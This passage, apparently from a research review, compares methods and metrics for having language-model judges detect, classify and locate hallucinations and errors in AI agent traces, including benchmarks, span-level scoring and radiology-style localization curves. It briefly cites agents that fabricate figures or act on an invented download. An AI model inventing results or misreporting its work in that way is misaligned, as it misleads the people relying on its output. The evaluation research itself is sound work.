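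Still, when only one of several defensible steps counts as correct, some reasonable answers score zero, and the judge's score is too low. The size of this effect is unknown, because nobody has scored the same judge on the same traces both ways, accepting one step and accepting any defensible step. MP-Bench also doesn't separate real differences of opinion from oversights. If only one expert marked a step, that expert may have had a stricter standard, noticed something the others missed, or made a mistake, and the experts didn't discuss their differences to find out which.

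### Which call, and which words?

Two readers can agree about what happened and when, and still mark different places. In TRAIL's malformed page-scrolling calls, for example, the model call produced the bad arguments, and the error message appeared in the tool call. The annotators marked the tool call in steps 4 and 5 and the model call in steps 6 and 7. Madvil and colleagues point out that the cause was identical each time.

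A written rule would settle that case, but a rule for which words to mark is harder to write. Suppose a summary says "the bridge opened in 1932 after six years of work", and the source gives 1934. One annotator might mark only "1932", another "opened in 1932", and a third the whole sentence, since the length of the work is now in doubt too.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) measured how much such boundaries matter. It combined six human-labeled datasets into 6,461 test examples, including summaries, translations and answers to questions. Each example is a single text, so errors don't propagate through a long trace. GPT-5-mini, prompted to reason first, marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 labeled spans (74.9%), but its F1 for individual words was only 0.498.

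Much of the difference comes from where the spans begin and end. Among the model's spans that overlapped a human one, those that were too long ran over by an average of 23 words, and those that were too short fell short by an average of 31. The model's F1 was 0.691 when scored by whole sentences. Annotation customs also differ across the source datasets, as some annotators mark as few words as possible and others mark much more. But the 74.9% is generous, because a judge that marked every word of every text would score 100%.

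Labeling mistakes may matter too. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 examine the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely, and it attributed 64% of them to errors by the human annotators. This is weak evidence, because one language model was judging another's misses and no person verified the judgments, but even a much lower rate of annotator error would affect the scores. Most of the other misses were subtle, such as a claim slightly broader than its source.

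### Do models find the step without naming it?

A model that names the wrong step may still have detected the error. Zheng and colleagues tested this in seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, as the models read Who&When traces. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognize the failing step from those activations.

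The probes did much better than the models' own answers. On the short traces, they found the right step in 37% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 11% to 24%. On the long traces, the probes reached 18% to 29% and the best prompting method reached 4% to 18%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to close this gap. In a language model, components called attention heads determine which earlier text influences the next word. They identified heads that tended to focus on the failing step, took a vote among those heads, and fed the winning step into other heads that shape the answer. This method, called grafting, needs labeled traces to choose the heads but doesn't need a label for the new trace. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's step accuracy on short traces to 30.2%,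 from 14.3% with the best prompt.

The improvement from grafting suggests that some of the information was in the model but didn't reach its answer. It is less clear how much the probes show, because they were trained on labeled Who&When traces and the prompted models weren't. A probe could have learned patterns in the dataset, such as where in a run the labels usually fall. On AFTraj, always naming the fourth turn was right about a quarter of the time. Zheng and colleagues compared their probes with prompts but not with a classifier that uses only a step's position, which would have tested this. The test sets are also small. On the long traces, the largest Qwen model's lead of 28.6% to 7.1% comes from getting eight traces right against two.

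It is also unclear whether stronger models have the same gap. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 name the right step in the short traces slightly more often than the best probe on a small model does. Outside researchers can't access these two models' activations.

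## Can better judging methods close the gap?

Most of the judges so far read a whole trace and, in a single answer, had to split it into claims, find the evidence for each claim, compare the two, and report where they conflict. *PROBE* (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on these jobs separately, with 12,000 cases of summarization, question answering and style transfer. The models had the most trouble finding the evidence, but extra training made them substantially better at it. All of them did considerably better when they worked in stages than when they answered a single prompt.

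Evidence is probably even harder to find in an agent trace, where it may appear many steps before the claim, among failed searches and abandoned ideas. Most methods researchers have tried on traces either give the judge less to read at a time or gather the evidence in advance.

### Reading one step at a time

Liu and colleagues tried the first approach on AgentHallu. They gave the judge the question and then the trace, one step at a time. After each step, the judge checked whether a hallucination had occurred. The test stopped at the first "yes", and that step counted as the judge's answer for location.

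| Judge (released in 2025) | Detection F1: whole trace | Detection F1: step by step | Right step: whole trace | Right step: step by step | Tokens: whole trace | Tokens: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 68.5% | 32.7% | 42.7% | 7,426 | 25,454 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.1% | 51.1% | 19.0% | 35.9% | 6,494 | 11,457 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8% | 52.2% | 21.2% | 31.2% | 5,017 | 15,630 |

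All three judges found the right step more often, by 10 to 17 points, while detection hardly changed. They used about two to three and a half times as many tokens.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no decision benefits from evidence across the whole trace, while reading in small pieces keeps the judge focused on one step. The stopping rule probably helps with location too, because the correct answer is the earliest responsible step, and a judge that reads in order reaches that step before its consequences. A judge with the whole trace also sees the consequences, which are often more obvious than the step itself.

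Reading in order has drawbacks for detection. The judge must judge each step before it sees later evidence, such as a tool result that contradicts an earlier claim. Each step is also another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of clean steps, independently of one another, it would flag about a third of clean eight-step traces (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34).

Some of the improvement in locating hallucinations may come from flagging more traces, which gives a judge more chances to name the right step. Liu and colleagues published only F1 for step-by-step detection, which isn't enough to tell how large this effect was.

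The stopping rule can also backfire, because one wrong "yes" early in the trace ends the search. On the short traces of Who&When, DeepSeek-V3 found the right step in 19.8% of cases when it read the whole trace, but in only 4.0% when it read one step at a time. Sun, Li and colleagues report this comparison in *Scope Delineation Before Localization* and propose a compromise. Their judge first makes a short list of suspicious steps, then rereads the whole trace with the list attached. It builds the list either by reading on after each "yes" or by applying two rules, which flag agents that exceed their role and agents that repeat a command.

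With GPT-4o as the judge, the two rules raised step accuracy over the best earlier prompt from 8.8% to 27.8% on the long traces and from 16.6% to 33.3% on the short traces. However, when Sun and colleagues filled the list with randomly chosen steps, GPT-4o still scored 31.7% on the short traces, only two fewer correct out of 126. A random list contains no information about the error, so nearly all of the gain on the short traces must have another cause, perhaps the wording of the prompt. The choice of steps mattered more on the long traces, where GPT-4o scored only 14.8% with random lists.

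### Judging each span separately

Madvil and colleagues divide the trace more thoroughly. Their judge examines one span (a model call or tool call) at a time, sometimes with neighboring spans for context, and answers narrow questions. For a model call, these include whether the output followed the instructions and whether the reasoning was sound. For a tool call, they include whether the call achieved its purpose and whether it returned an error. Most answers are scores from 1 to 5 with a written reason, and a span fails if a score is below a set threshold.

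Some problems appear only across several spans, so other checks cover an agent's work as a whole. They test whether the agent followed its plan, covered the task with its tool calls, avoided wasting calls, and answered the request in its final output.

None of these checks uses TRAIL's error categories, so another language model reads the failed checks and the reasons for them, then gives each flagged span a TRAIL category. It doesn't judge the span again.

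Madvil and colleagues ran the whole system with GPT-5.4 in 2026 and compared it with GPT-5.4 reading each trace in a single pass.

| Score on TRAIL | GAIA: single pass | GAIA: span by span | SWE-bench: single pass | SWE-bench: span by span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type F1 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |
| Location accuracy | 0.292 | 0.823 | 0.070 | 0.860 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.146 | 0.616 | 0.014 | 0.638 |

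The span-by-span system also handled every trace, including those too long for a single pass. It did much better on some types on which earlier judges had scored poorly. For example, its F1 on Context Handling Failures was 0.58, compared with 0.18 for the best judge of 2025.

The location scores cover only the spans that the judge flagged, so they don't penalize missed errors. A judge that flagged a single span in the whole dataset, correctly, would score 1.0. A location score of 0.823 means that about four in five flags landed on a span with a labeled error, but the number of errors the system missed is unknown. Joint accuracy also ignores missed errors. Type F1 does penalize missed categories, and it rose much less.

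The single-pass location scores are also suspiciously low. About 29% of TRAIL's spans contain an error, so a judge that flagged spans at random would score about 0.29 for location, although the share may differ between GAIA and SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 scored 0.070 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, even though Claude named the types of error fairly well.

One possible reason is that TRAIL identifies each span by a long string of letters and digits. A single-pass judge has to copy the right string out of a trace that may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a judge that receives one span at a time doesn't have to search for it. Part of the twelvefold improvement on SWE-bench may therefore come from avoiding this search rather than from recognizing errors better, though more accurate locations would still help a developer.

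A judge can flag a hallucination correctly but explain it poorly. In the example of the agent that invented two airflow figures, the final answer failed its check with a score of 2 out of 5, but the judge's printed explanation includes the claim that the response "correctly represents" those figures.

Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's capability. Their comparison does show that a single pass made poor use of GPT-5.4, but they ran their system with only this model, so the effect of a weaker or stronger judge is unknown. Dividing the work into stages isn't always enough, either. AgentCompass, which also does this, had a location accuracy of only 0.250 on SWE-bench. Model capability clearly matters on Who&When, where newer models do far better than GPT-4o. Madvil and colleagues were also testing their own company's method and give no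 figures for its running cost, so an independent test would be valuable.

False alarms could be a problem in ordinary use because, by default, one failed span makes the whole trace fail. TRAIL has about 13 spans per trace, so a judge that wrongly failed 5% of clean spans would fail about half of all clean traces. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that a trivial fault shouldn't make a whole trace fail, and call for better ways to combine the span verdicts.

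### Following claims through the trace

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* introduces DRIFT, a method that divides the work by claim instead of by span. A language model first reads the whole trace and builds a ledger of the claims that matter to the agent's answer. For each claim, the ledger records where it first appears, where the agent begins to rely on it, which later spans reuse it, and whether the agent still treats it as tentative.

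The method then searches the trace for evidence for each important claim and rates the support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Finally, it traces how the agent used the poorly supported claims and flags the spans where the agent commits to one, builds on it or puts it in the final answer. It doesn't flag ideas that the agent only tried out in a search and then dropped.

In the snooker example, the ledger would contain the claim that the match was the 2021 UK Championship final. The agent relied on this claim from the first span but had checked few of the clues, so its support would be weak. DRIFT should flag the first span as well as the contradiction in the seventh.

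The next table compares DRIFT with the same models reading the trace in one pass. All the tests took place in 2026.

| Judge | Span F1: alone | Span F1: with DRIFT | First error: alone | First error: with DRIFT | First error on hard traces, with DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% | 7.5% |
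| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% | 9.0% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 30 percentage points for both span-level localization and first-error accuracy. That figure is about right for span F1, but first-error accuracy rose by only 4 to 13 points, and DRIFT is much better at finding some of the errors than at finding the first one.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. The team also gave the task to two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Running on GPT-5.4, Codex had a span F1 score of 34.5% and Claude Code had 37.7%, not much better than GPT-5.4 alone. Running on DeepSeek-V3.2, both did worse than the model alone.

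When the team added DRIFT's parts one at a time, the ledger brought the largest gain. This is consistent with PROBE, where finding evidence was the weakest stage, because the ledger does part of that search by recording where each claim came from and where the agent reused it. DRIFT needs more tokens than a single pass, but the team considers the increase reasonable for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception because it used more than half of its tokens for thinking.

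### Checking the trace against written rules

*AgentRx* gathers a different kind of evidence, a list of broken rules. A language model writes the rules for each trace, using the descriptions of the tools, any written policy, and what has happened so far. Each rule states when it applies and what must then be true. In one example, a shopping agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. The rule checks that number against a count of the available options in the tool's reply.

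Ordinary code can check a rule like this, while a language model checks rules that need interpretation. The judge then reads the trace, the list of violations with their evidence, and a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each type of failure. It chooses the critical step and the failure type, and may ignore a violation that seems irrelevant.

*AgentRx* tested several versions of the method on 170 failed traces, with GPT-5 as the judge. The table shows the version that writes new rules at each step and uses both the violations and the checklist.

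| Traces | Right step: judge alone | Right step: with rules and checklist | Right type: judge alone | Right type: with rules and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (39) | 29.9% | 39.3% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Cloud-service incidents (42) | 80.2% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| Web and file tasks (44) | 32.6% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 42.4% |
| Mixed traces from earlier datasets (45) | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

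The paper's headline 75% improvement in finding the step is an average relative gain over an adapted version of the Who&When method. Compared with the same judge without the extra evidence, the gains in this table are at most 10 points for location and 16 for type. The paper's main results are slightly higher because they use the best version for each group of traces.

In all four groups, the evidence helped the judge more with naming the type than with finding the location. On the retail traces, for example, when the agent had misunderstood the user's goal, the judge chose the right label in only 5.6% of judgments with the checklist alone, but in 61.1% with the violations added. Without the violations, it often chose a catch-all category for failures to follow instructions or a plan.

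The judge alone cost about $0.05 per trace. A cheaper version of *AgentRx*, which writes all the rules at once, cost $0.18, mostly for writing the rules. The step-by-step version in the table has no published price.

A real violation can still mislead the judge. In one trace, an agent planned its next steps as if it had downloaded a PDF, when it had not. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the agent. The block was real, and the method drew the judge's attention to it. As a result, the judge attributed the failure to the filter instead of the earlier invented download.

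### Training a judge for the task

Another approach is to train a model specifically to find errors. The main obstacle is the shortage of labeled traces. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 2,000 automatically, partly by rerunning failed traces with corrections.

For each failed trace, DeepSeek-R1 received the error messages and the correct answer, and proposed a small correction to the first step without giving away the solution. The agents continued from the corrected step. If they failed again, DeepSeek-R1 corrected the second step instead, and so on until the agents succeeded. The step whose correction led to success became the label. The team also planted faults in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed.

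This procedure runs the experiment that most annotators only imagine. But it makes only one attempt at each step, so a lucky rerun could put the label on too early a step.

Zhang and colleagues used these traces to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent and half for naming the right step. An answer one step off still earned about 61% of the step reward. The resulting judge, AgenTracer-8B, got these scores on Who&When without seeing the correct answers to the agents' questions.

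| Judge (tested in 2025) | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 19.0% |

Training made a small model with 8 billion parameters about as good at this task as Claude Sonnet 4. On the long traces, the difference between them may be one trace out of 58. Newer general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, have since overtaken both on part of the same dataset. The small model should still be much cheaper to run.

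*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents models trained to do three tasks together. Given a task and a model's reply, they name one of 11 types of hallucination, mark the words concerned and write a corrected reply. The team had GPT-4o plant errors in correct replies, such as a contradiction or an invented source, and trained the models on about 90,000 examples. The test set contains 1,124 replies with a planted error and 1,124 without.

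| Model | Hallucination or not | Right type, or correctly "none" | F1 for marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 40.3% | 57.8% |
| HAD, 14 billion parameters | 89.1% | 83.1% | 76.0% |

Training narrowed the gap between detection and classification from 23 points to 6. The paper's results for individual types imply a lower type accuracy of about 76%, which would leave a gap of 13 points. Learning the types didn't harm detection on this test. HAD detected hallucinations slightly better than a version that also marked and corrected them but gave a yes or no instead of a type.

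HAD's weakest results were on two types of factual error, which it often labeled as correct because it lacked the relevant knowledge. When Xu and colleagues added a Wikipedia passage to the input, F1 on one of these types, wrong inferences about facts, rose from 26.9% to 52.2%, so missing evidence was part of the problem here too.

HAD's success may not carry over to ordinary use. Each test reply has at most one marked error, planted by the same process as the training errors. On FaithBench, a collection of summaries by modern language models, HAD detected errors with a balanced accuracy of 51.9%, barely better than guessing. Xu and colleagues tested it only on single replies, which are much simpler than agent traces.

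### Is the gap fixed?

The AgentHallu results suggest that the gap depends heavily on how the judge reads the trace. We can correct the scores for guessing as before, but we use F1 for detection because the step-by-step results don't include plain accuracy. When GPT-5 read the whole trace at once, its corrected scores were 42.1 for detection and 26.3 for location. When it read step by step, they were 38.8 and 37.2, so the gap shrank from about 16 points to less than 2. For DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, the location score was well above the detection score.

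These figures are rough because the location score still excludes clean traces. A judge that stops at the first step it flags will also tend to name early steps, so random guessing may be too low a baseline. But the change is large, and it came from presenting the same traces to the same models differently, so much of the gap on AgentHallu can't be inherent to the task.

Judges still often fail to locate errors, even when better methods narrow the gap. With step-by-step reading, GPT-5 named the wrong step, or none, in more than half of the hallucinated traces. DRIFT's best result for first errors was 24.1%. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than the strongest models of December 2026. Stronger judges may find more errors without special methods, as the recent results on Who&When suggest, or they may benefit from these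 methods even more than the tested models did.

It is also unclear how most of these methods would affect false alarms. Apart from AgentHallu, the trace datasets in these tests contain few or no error-free runs, so a judge could assume that each run contained an error. A developer who checks every run can't assume that, and a method that looks harder for errors may also report more that aren't there.

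## How should an evaluation score type and location?

Some scores in these tests leave out the judge's false alarms, and others leave out the errors it missed. A judge can get a high score of either kind and still be of little use to a developer. An invented example shows how to count both.

Suppose a judge reads 100 traces, 60 of which contain a hallucination according to careful human labels. It flags 54 of the 60, along with 8 of the 40 clean traces. In 32 of those 54 traces, it names exactly the right types. It names the right step in 22 and gets both right in 15. Its detection precision is 87.1% (54/62), its recall is 90% (54/60), and its F1 is 88.5%.

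So the judge detects hallucinations well, but it fully diagnoses only 15. That number becomes a different percentage depending on the denominator.

| Denominator | Fully diagnosed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 hallucinated traces | 25.0% | How many of the real problems the judge explains correctly |
| The 54 hallucinated traces it flagged | 27.8% | How well it diagnoses a hallucination that it has detected |
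| All 62 traces it flagged | 24.2% | How often a developer can rely on one of its reports |

An evaluation should give at least the first two, because either alone can mislead. For example, a second judge that flags only 20 of the 60 hallucinated traces but fully diagnoses 15 of them would also score 25% on the first measure, but 75% on the second. This judge needs to detect more hallucinations. The original judge needs to diagnose them better, because even if it caught all 60 and diagnosed them at its present rate, its score on the first measure would rise only from 25% to 27.8%.

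### Type

Exact type match gives credit only when the judge names every type in the trace and adds none. In the example it is 32/60, or 53.3%, of the hallucinated traces. Jaccard overlap gives partial credit:

Jaccard overlap = types that both the judge and the human named / types that either of them named

Jaccard overlap can give a careless answer a higher score than a thoughtful one with a single mistake. The Chiller 6 trace has two hallucination types, procedural and factual. A judge that answers "factual" gets 1/2, and one that answers "factual and logical" gets 1/3, but one that names all five types gets 2/5.

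Badave and colleagues report an average Jaccard overlap of 0.746 for the 141 industrial traces that both their judge and human reviewers flagged. The 82 exact matches each count as 1, so the other 59 answers averaged about 0.39, and many of them were partly right.

Neither measure shows which types are difficult to identify. That requires a separate F1 for each type, calculated here on the 224 industrial traces with complete labels.

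| Type | Human labels | Found by the judge | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 95 | 78 | 26 | 0.784 |
| Factual | 65 | 50 | 24 | 0.719 |
| Scope | 48 | 32 | 9 | 0.719 |
| Logical | 21 | 4 | 6 | 0.258 |
| Referential | 17 | 3 | 7 | 0.222 |

The macro average of these scores counts each type equally and is 0.54, while the weighted average counts each type in proportion to its number of human labels and is 0.67. If the judge stopped flagging logical and referential hallucinations, its weighted average would fall only to 0.63, but its macro average would fall to 0.44.

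The weighted average better reflects the errors a developer will usually see, while the macro average is better for checking that a judge can handle every type. The macro average is also less stable. If the judge had found one more referential hallucination, its F1 for that type would have risen from 0.222 to 0.286.

### Location

Step accuracy is the share of hallucinated traces in which the judge names the labeled step. In the example it is 22/60, or 36.7%. This works when both the human and the judge name a single step. If they can mark several, an evaluation can use first-error accuracy, as on TELBench, but it should also score all the marked spans. First-error accuracy alone gives the judge no credit for a trace if it raises one false alarm early on.

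Some evaluations could also accept a near miss, such as a neighboring step. Suppose every trace in the example has eight steps, and no hallucination starts in the first or last. The judge names the exact step in 22 of its 54 flagged traces (40.7%) and comes within one step in 31 (57.4%). But a random guess would be exactly right 1/8 of the time and within one step 3/8 of the time. After correction for guessing, both scores are about 32 out of 100, so accepting near misses raises the judge's raw score without showing any extra skill.

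A near miss can also send a developer to the wrong place. In the Chiller 6 trace, for example, the step before the hallucination is a failed tool call by a different agent. Tolerating near misses makes more sense when two neighboring units belong to the same action, such as a model call that writes bad arguments and the tool call that receives them.

The main choice in scoring marked words is how to treat partial overlap. Suppose a human marks "opened in 1932" in the earlier sentence, "the bridge opened in 1932 after six years of work". One judge marks only "1932" and another marks the whole sentence. Neither matches the human's mark exactly, and both happen to have a character F1 of 0.44, so that score can't distinguish a mark that is too narrow from one that is too wide.

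Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, propose a measure that can. Their Span Coverage F1 counts a judge's span as correct if it lies entirely inside a human one, so "1932" scores 1 and the whole sentence scores 0. They tested it on 154 English texts from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which several people marked the hallucinated words in each text. They treated one person's marks as a judge's answer and compared them with the others'.

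| Measure | Compared with the words most others marked | Compared with all words anyone else marked | A single character marked in each human span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The same human marks score from 0.071 to 0.750, depending on the measure and the reference. The last column is a stress test of Span Coverage F1. Marking one character inside each human span earns a perfect score, even though it covers only 3.1% of the marked text. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 with a measure of overlap.

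The first column also gives a human benchmark. On these texts, a judge with a character F1 of 0.65 would agree with the majority about as well as another person does.

### Both together

Joint accuracy requires the right type and the right location for the same error. We can't calculate it from the separate scores. In the example, 32 correct type sets and 22 correct steps among 54 traces could overlap in 0 to 22 traces. If the two were independent, we would expect an overlap of about 13. The actual overlap is 15, which is little evidence that a judge is more likely to name the right type when it finds the right step.

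A judge can get high joint accuracy by reporting very few errors if the errors it misses don't lower its score, as in the version that Madvil and colleagues used on TRAIL. For example, a judge that reports only five errors across the 100 example traces and gets four completely right can score well, even if it misses many others.

| | Original judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 62 | 5 |
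| Fully correct reports | 15 | 4 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 24.2% | 80.0% |
| Share of the 60 hallucinations fully diagnosed | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| F1 of these two shares | 24.6% | 12.3% |

An evaluation should report both precision, the share of a judge's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of labeled errors that the judge diagnosed correctly. F1 can summarize the two. On precision alone, the cautious judge would win easily, although it left 56 of the 60 hallucinations undiagnosed. Scoring only recall would reward a judge for reporting everything.

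### How radiologists score location

Radiologists have long faced a similar problem. In the usual method, receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, a reader rates how likely an image is to contain a lesion somewhere. Dev Chakraborty points out in *The FROC paradigm* that readers then get credit for a diseased image even if they were looking at the wrong spot. This credit adds noise, so a study needs more patients to tell two readers apart.

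Localization ROC analysis removes it. The reader rates every image and marks its most suspicious spot, even if nothing looks very suspicious. Lin and Gifford (2026), in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, explain that a true positive counts only if the reader detects the lesion and marks it within an acceptable distance. The analysis then varies the rating needed to call an image diseased and plots correctly located positives against false alarms on healthy images.

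An ordinary ROC curve always reaches 100% once the reader calls every image diseased. A localization curve may stop below 100%, as *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm* (2021) notes for liver scans, because changing the threshold cannot correct a mark in the wrong place.

To use this method on traces, a judge would give each trace a confidence score and name its most suspicious step. The judge in the example has a false-alarm rate of 20%, where its ordinary curve is at 90% but its localization curve is at 36.7%. If it lowered its threshold until it flagged every trace, it could find the right step in at most six more traces, so its localization curve could never rise above 46.7%.

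Localization curves would make it fairer to compare judges that flag different numbers of traces, because we could compare them at the same false-alarm rate. On AgentHallu, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro had better step accuracy than GPT-5 partly because it flagged more traces. AgentHallu's judges gave only a yes or no, so to draw their curves, someone would have to run them again and ask for confidence scores. A random guesser choosing among eight steps would have an area under the curve of about 0.06, not the usual 0.5.

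For images with several lesions, free-response analysis (FROC) lets readers mark as many places as they like. It plots the share of lesions found against the number of false marks per image. Chakraborty's *Empirical plots from FROC data* warns against using the area under this plot as a score, because the number of false marks has no upper limit. It describes an alternative plot that replaces that number with the share of healthy images that have at least one false mark. The same approach would suit TRAIL or TELBench, where one trace can contain many errors, but only with enough clean traces to measure false alarms.

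Radiologists also need a rule for how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as correct. For a round lesion 10 mm across, Chakraborty suggests accepting any mark within 10 mm of its center. He advises against applying such rules rigidly, however, and recommends asking an independent radiologist about doubtful cases. Evaluators of traces could likewise ask an independent reviewer about disputed steps.

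### Guessing, clean traces and uncertainty

A random guess is often too weak a baseline, because a judge can beat it by favoring the most common answers. Suppose that "procedural" alone is the correct type set in 15 of the 60 hallucinated traces, step 5 is the correct step in 18, and both are correct in 6. A program that always answered "procedural" and step 5, without reading any of these traces, would score 25% on type, 30% on location and 10% on both together.

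| Measure | Judge | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection F1 | 88.5% | 75.0% |
| Exact type match, all hallucinated traces | 53.3% | 25.0% |
| Step accuracy, all hallucinated traces | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Joint accuracy, all hallucinated traces | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Clean traces cleared | 80.0% | 0% |

The judge scores far above the best fixed answer on type but only slightly above it on location, a difference that a random baseline of 12.5% would have hidden. The best fixed answer should be chosen using separate training data, so that the test labels don't inflate the baseline's score.

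Liu and colleagues leave clean traces out of AgentHallu's location score so that they don't dominate it. That is reasonable if the evaluation also reports false alarms, because clean traces are often much more common in ordinary use than in a benchmark. Suppose the example judge reads 1,000 traces, and only 100 contain a hallucination. At the same rates, it would flag 90 of those 100 and 180 of the 900 clean traces, and it would fully diagnose 25 of the 90. Only about 9% of its 270 reports would be completely right, down from 24.2%.

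Every percentage should come with its count and a margin of error. The judge's 15 full diagnoses out of 60 give a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 37%. Rare types have wider intervals, such as 6% to 41% for the industrial judge's success rate on referential hallucinations. The intervals for the industrial data may be too narrow, because its 225 traces cover only 42 questions and traces of the same question may fail in similar ways. Resampling whole questions instead of single traces would account for this.

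Agreement between human labelers shows how much of the judge's remaining error could come from the labels. At least two people should independently label some of the traces, including the clean ones, without seeing the judge's answer. If they agreed on both type and step in 36 of the 60 hallucinated traces, the judge's 25% would look less poor compared with their 60% than with a perfect score. The evaluation should also report agreement on type and on step separately, since unclear definitions might affect only one.

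### Partial credit and weights

If the correct type for an invented sensor reading is "referential", calling it "factual" is a smaller mistake than calling it "scope". An evaluation could give half credit when the judge chooses a related type, but someone would have to decide which types are related and justify giving half. Partial credit also raises the expected score from guessing. Reporting two scores is clearer, one for the exact type and one for a broader family of types. The difference between them shows how many mistakes come from confusing types in the same family.

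Severity weights, which make serious errors count for more than minor ones, raise a similar problem. Suppose 12 of the 60 hallucinations in the example are serious, and the judge fully diagnoses only one of them. If a serious hallucination counts twice as much as a minor one, the judge's joint accuracy falls from 25% to 22.2%. If it counts five times as much, joint accuracy falls to 17.6%. Neither weight is obviously right, and reporting that the judge fully diagnosed 1 of 12 serious hallucinations is more informative than either score.

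The severity labels also need checking. In the TRAIL trace with the malformed page-scrolling calls, annotators rated the error as medium in steps 4 and 5 but low in step 6, although the cause was the same. Weighting errors by severity would carry that inconsistency into the score.

In radiology, Chakraborty describes weighting each lesion by how dangerous it is while still counting each patient equally, however many lesions they have. An evaluation of traces could do the same by making the error weights in each trace add up to 1. Otherwise a few traces with dozens of errors could determine the result.

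Where experts accept several origins for the same failure, it can help to give more weight to the steps they agree on most, as In and colleagues did in MP-Bench's ranking score. But the choice of weights and the number of places counted can change which judge scores higher. On the long runs, GPT-4.1 led GPT-5.1 when only the first five places counted and steps with high agreement received extra weight. When the whole ranking counted and the weights were proportional to agreement, GPT-5.1 led by 0.55 to 0.50.

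GPT-4.1's score on the long runs rose from 0.44 with three attempts per trace to 0.46 with ten, so a fair comparison has to give every judge the same number of attempts.

A simpler rule is to accept any step that at least two of three experts marked, and to report the resulting score next to the strict one. In MP-Bench, 44% of the steps that at least one expert marked would qualify. The rule would exclude some steps that caused the failure but that only one expert noticed, so disputed cases still need discussion.

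### Choosing the error type in advance

All these scores depend on someone examining an error and deciding its type. An evaluation can instead use questions that each test for one kind of error, so that a wrong answer already has a label. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 9,448 test items in four groups.

The first group tests for incorrect or outdated knowledge. The second tests for missing knowledge, with questions about fictional things, private information and news from after most of the models' training. The third tests reasoning, with the necessary facts supplied in the prompt. The fourth tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding certain words or using a strict format. The table gives the "hallucination rate" in each group for three of the 24 models.

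| Model | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same average, but Gemini did worse when it lacked the necessary knowledge, and Claude did worse at following instructions. Separate scores can also show when reducing one type of error increases another. When Wu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematical reasoning, its error rate on mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but its error rate on instructions rose from 35.3% to 61.9%.

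This design avoids arguments about labels and makes it easy to collect enough examples of a rare type. But the cause of a failure can still be uncertain. A model can fail a reasoning question because it misread the instructions, and PRISM would still count the failure under reasoning. For open-ended tasks, the "hallucination rate" comes from a language model's scores of 0 to 5, so it reflects the quality of the answers, not just the share that contain a hallucination.

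PRISM also tests the models that make errors, not the judges that look for them, and most of its items are single questions with no trace to search. The closest equivalent for judges is a test with errors of a known type planted at a known step. Planted errors suit controlled comparisons between types, but we need labels on natural errors to measure how often each type occurs in real work and whether a judge recognizes it there.

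### Do scores carry over to other datasets?

Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes both the judge and the benchmark, not just the judge. Two scores are directly comparable only if the benchmarks have similar enough examples, definitions, labeled units and scoring rules. A judge with 40% step accuracy on both AgentHallu and Who&When therefore isn't necessarily equally good at both.

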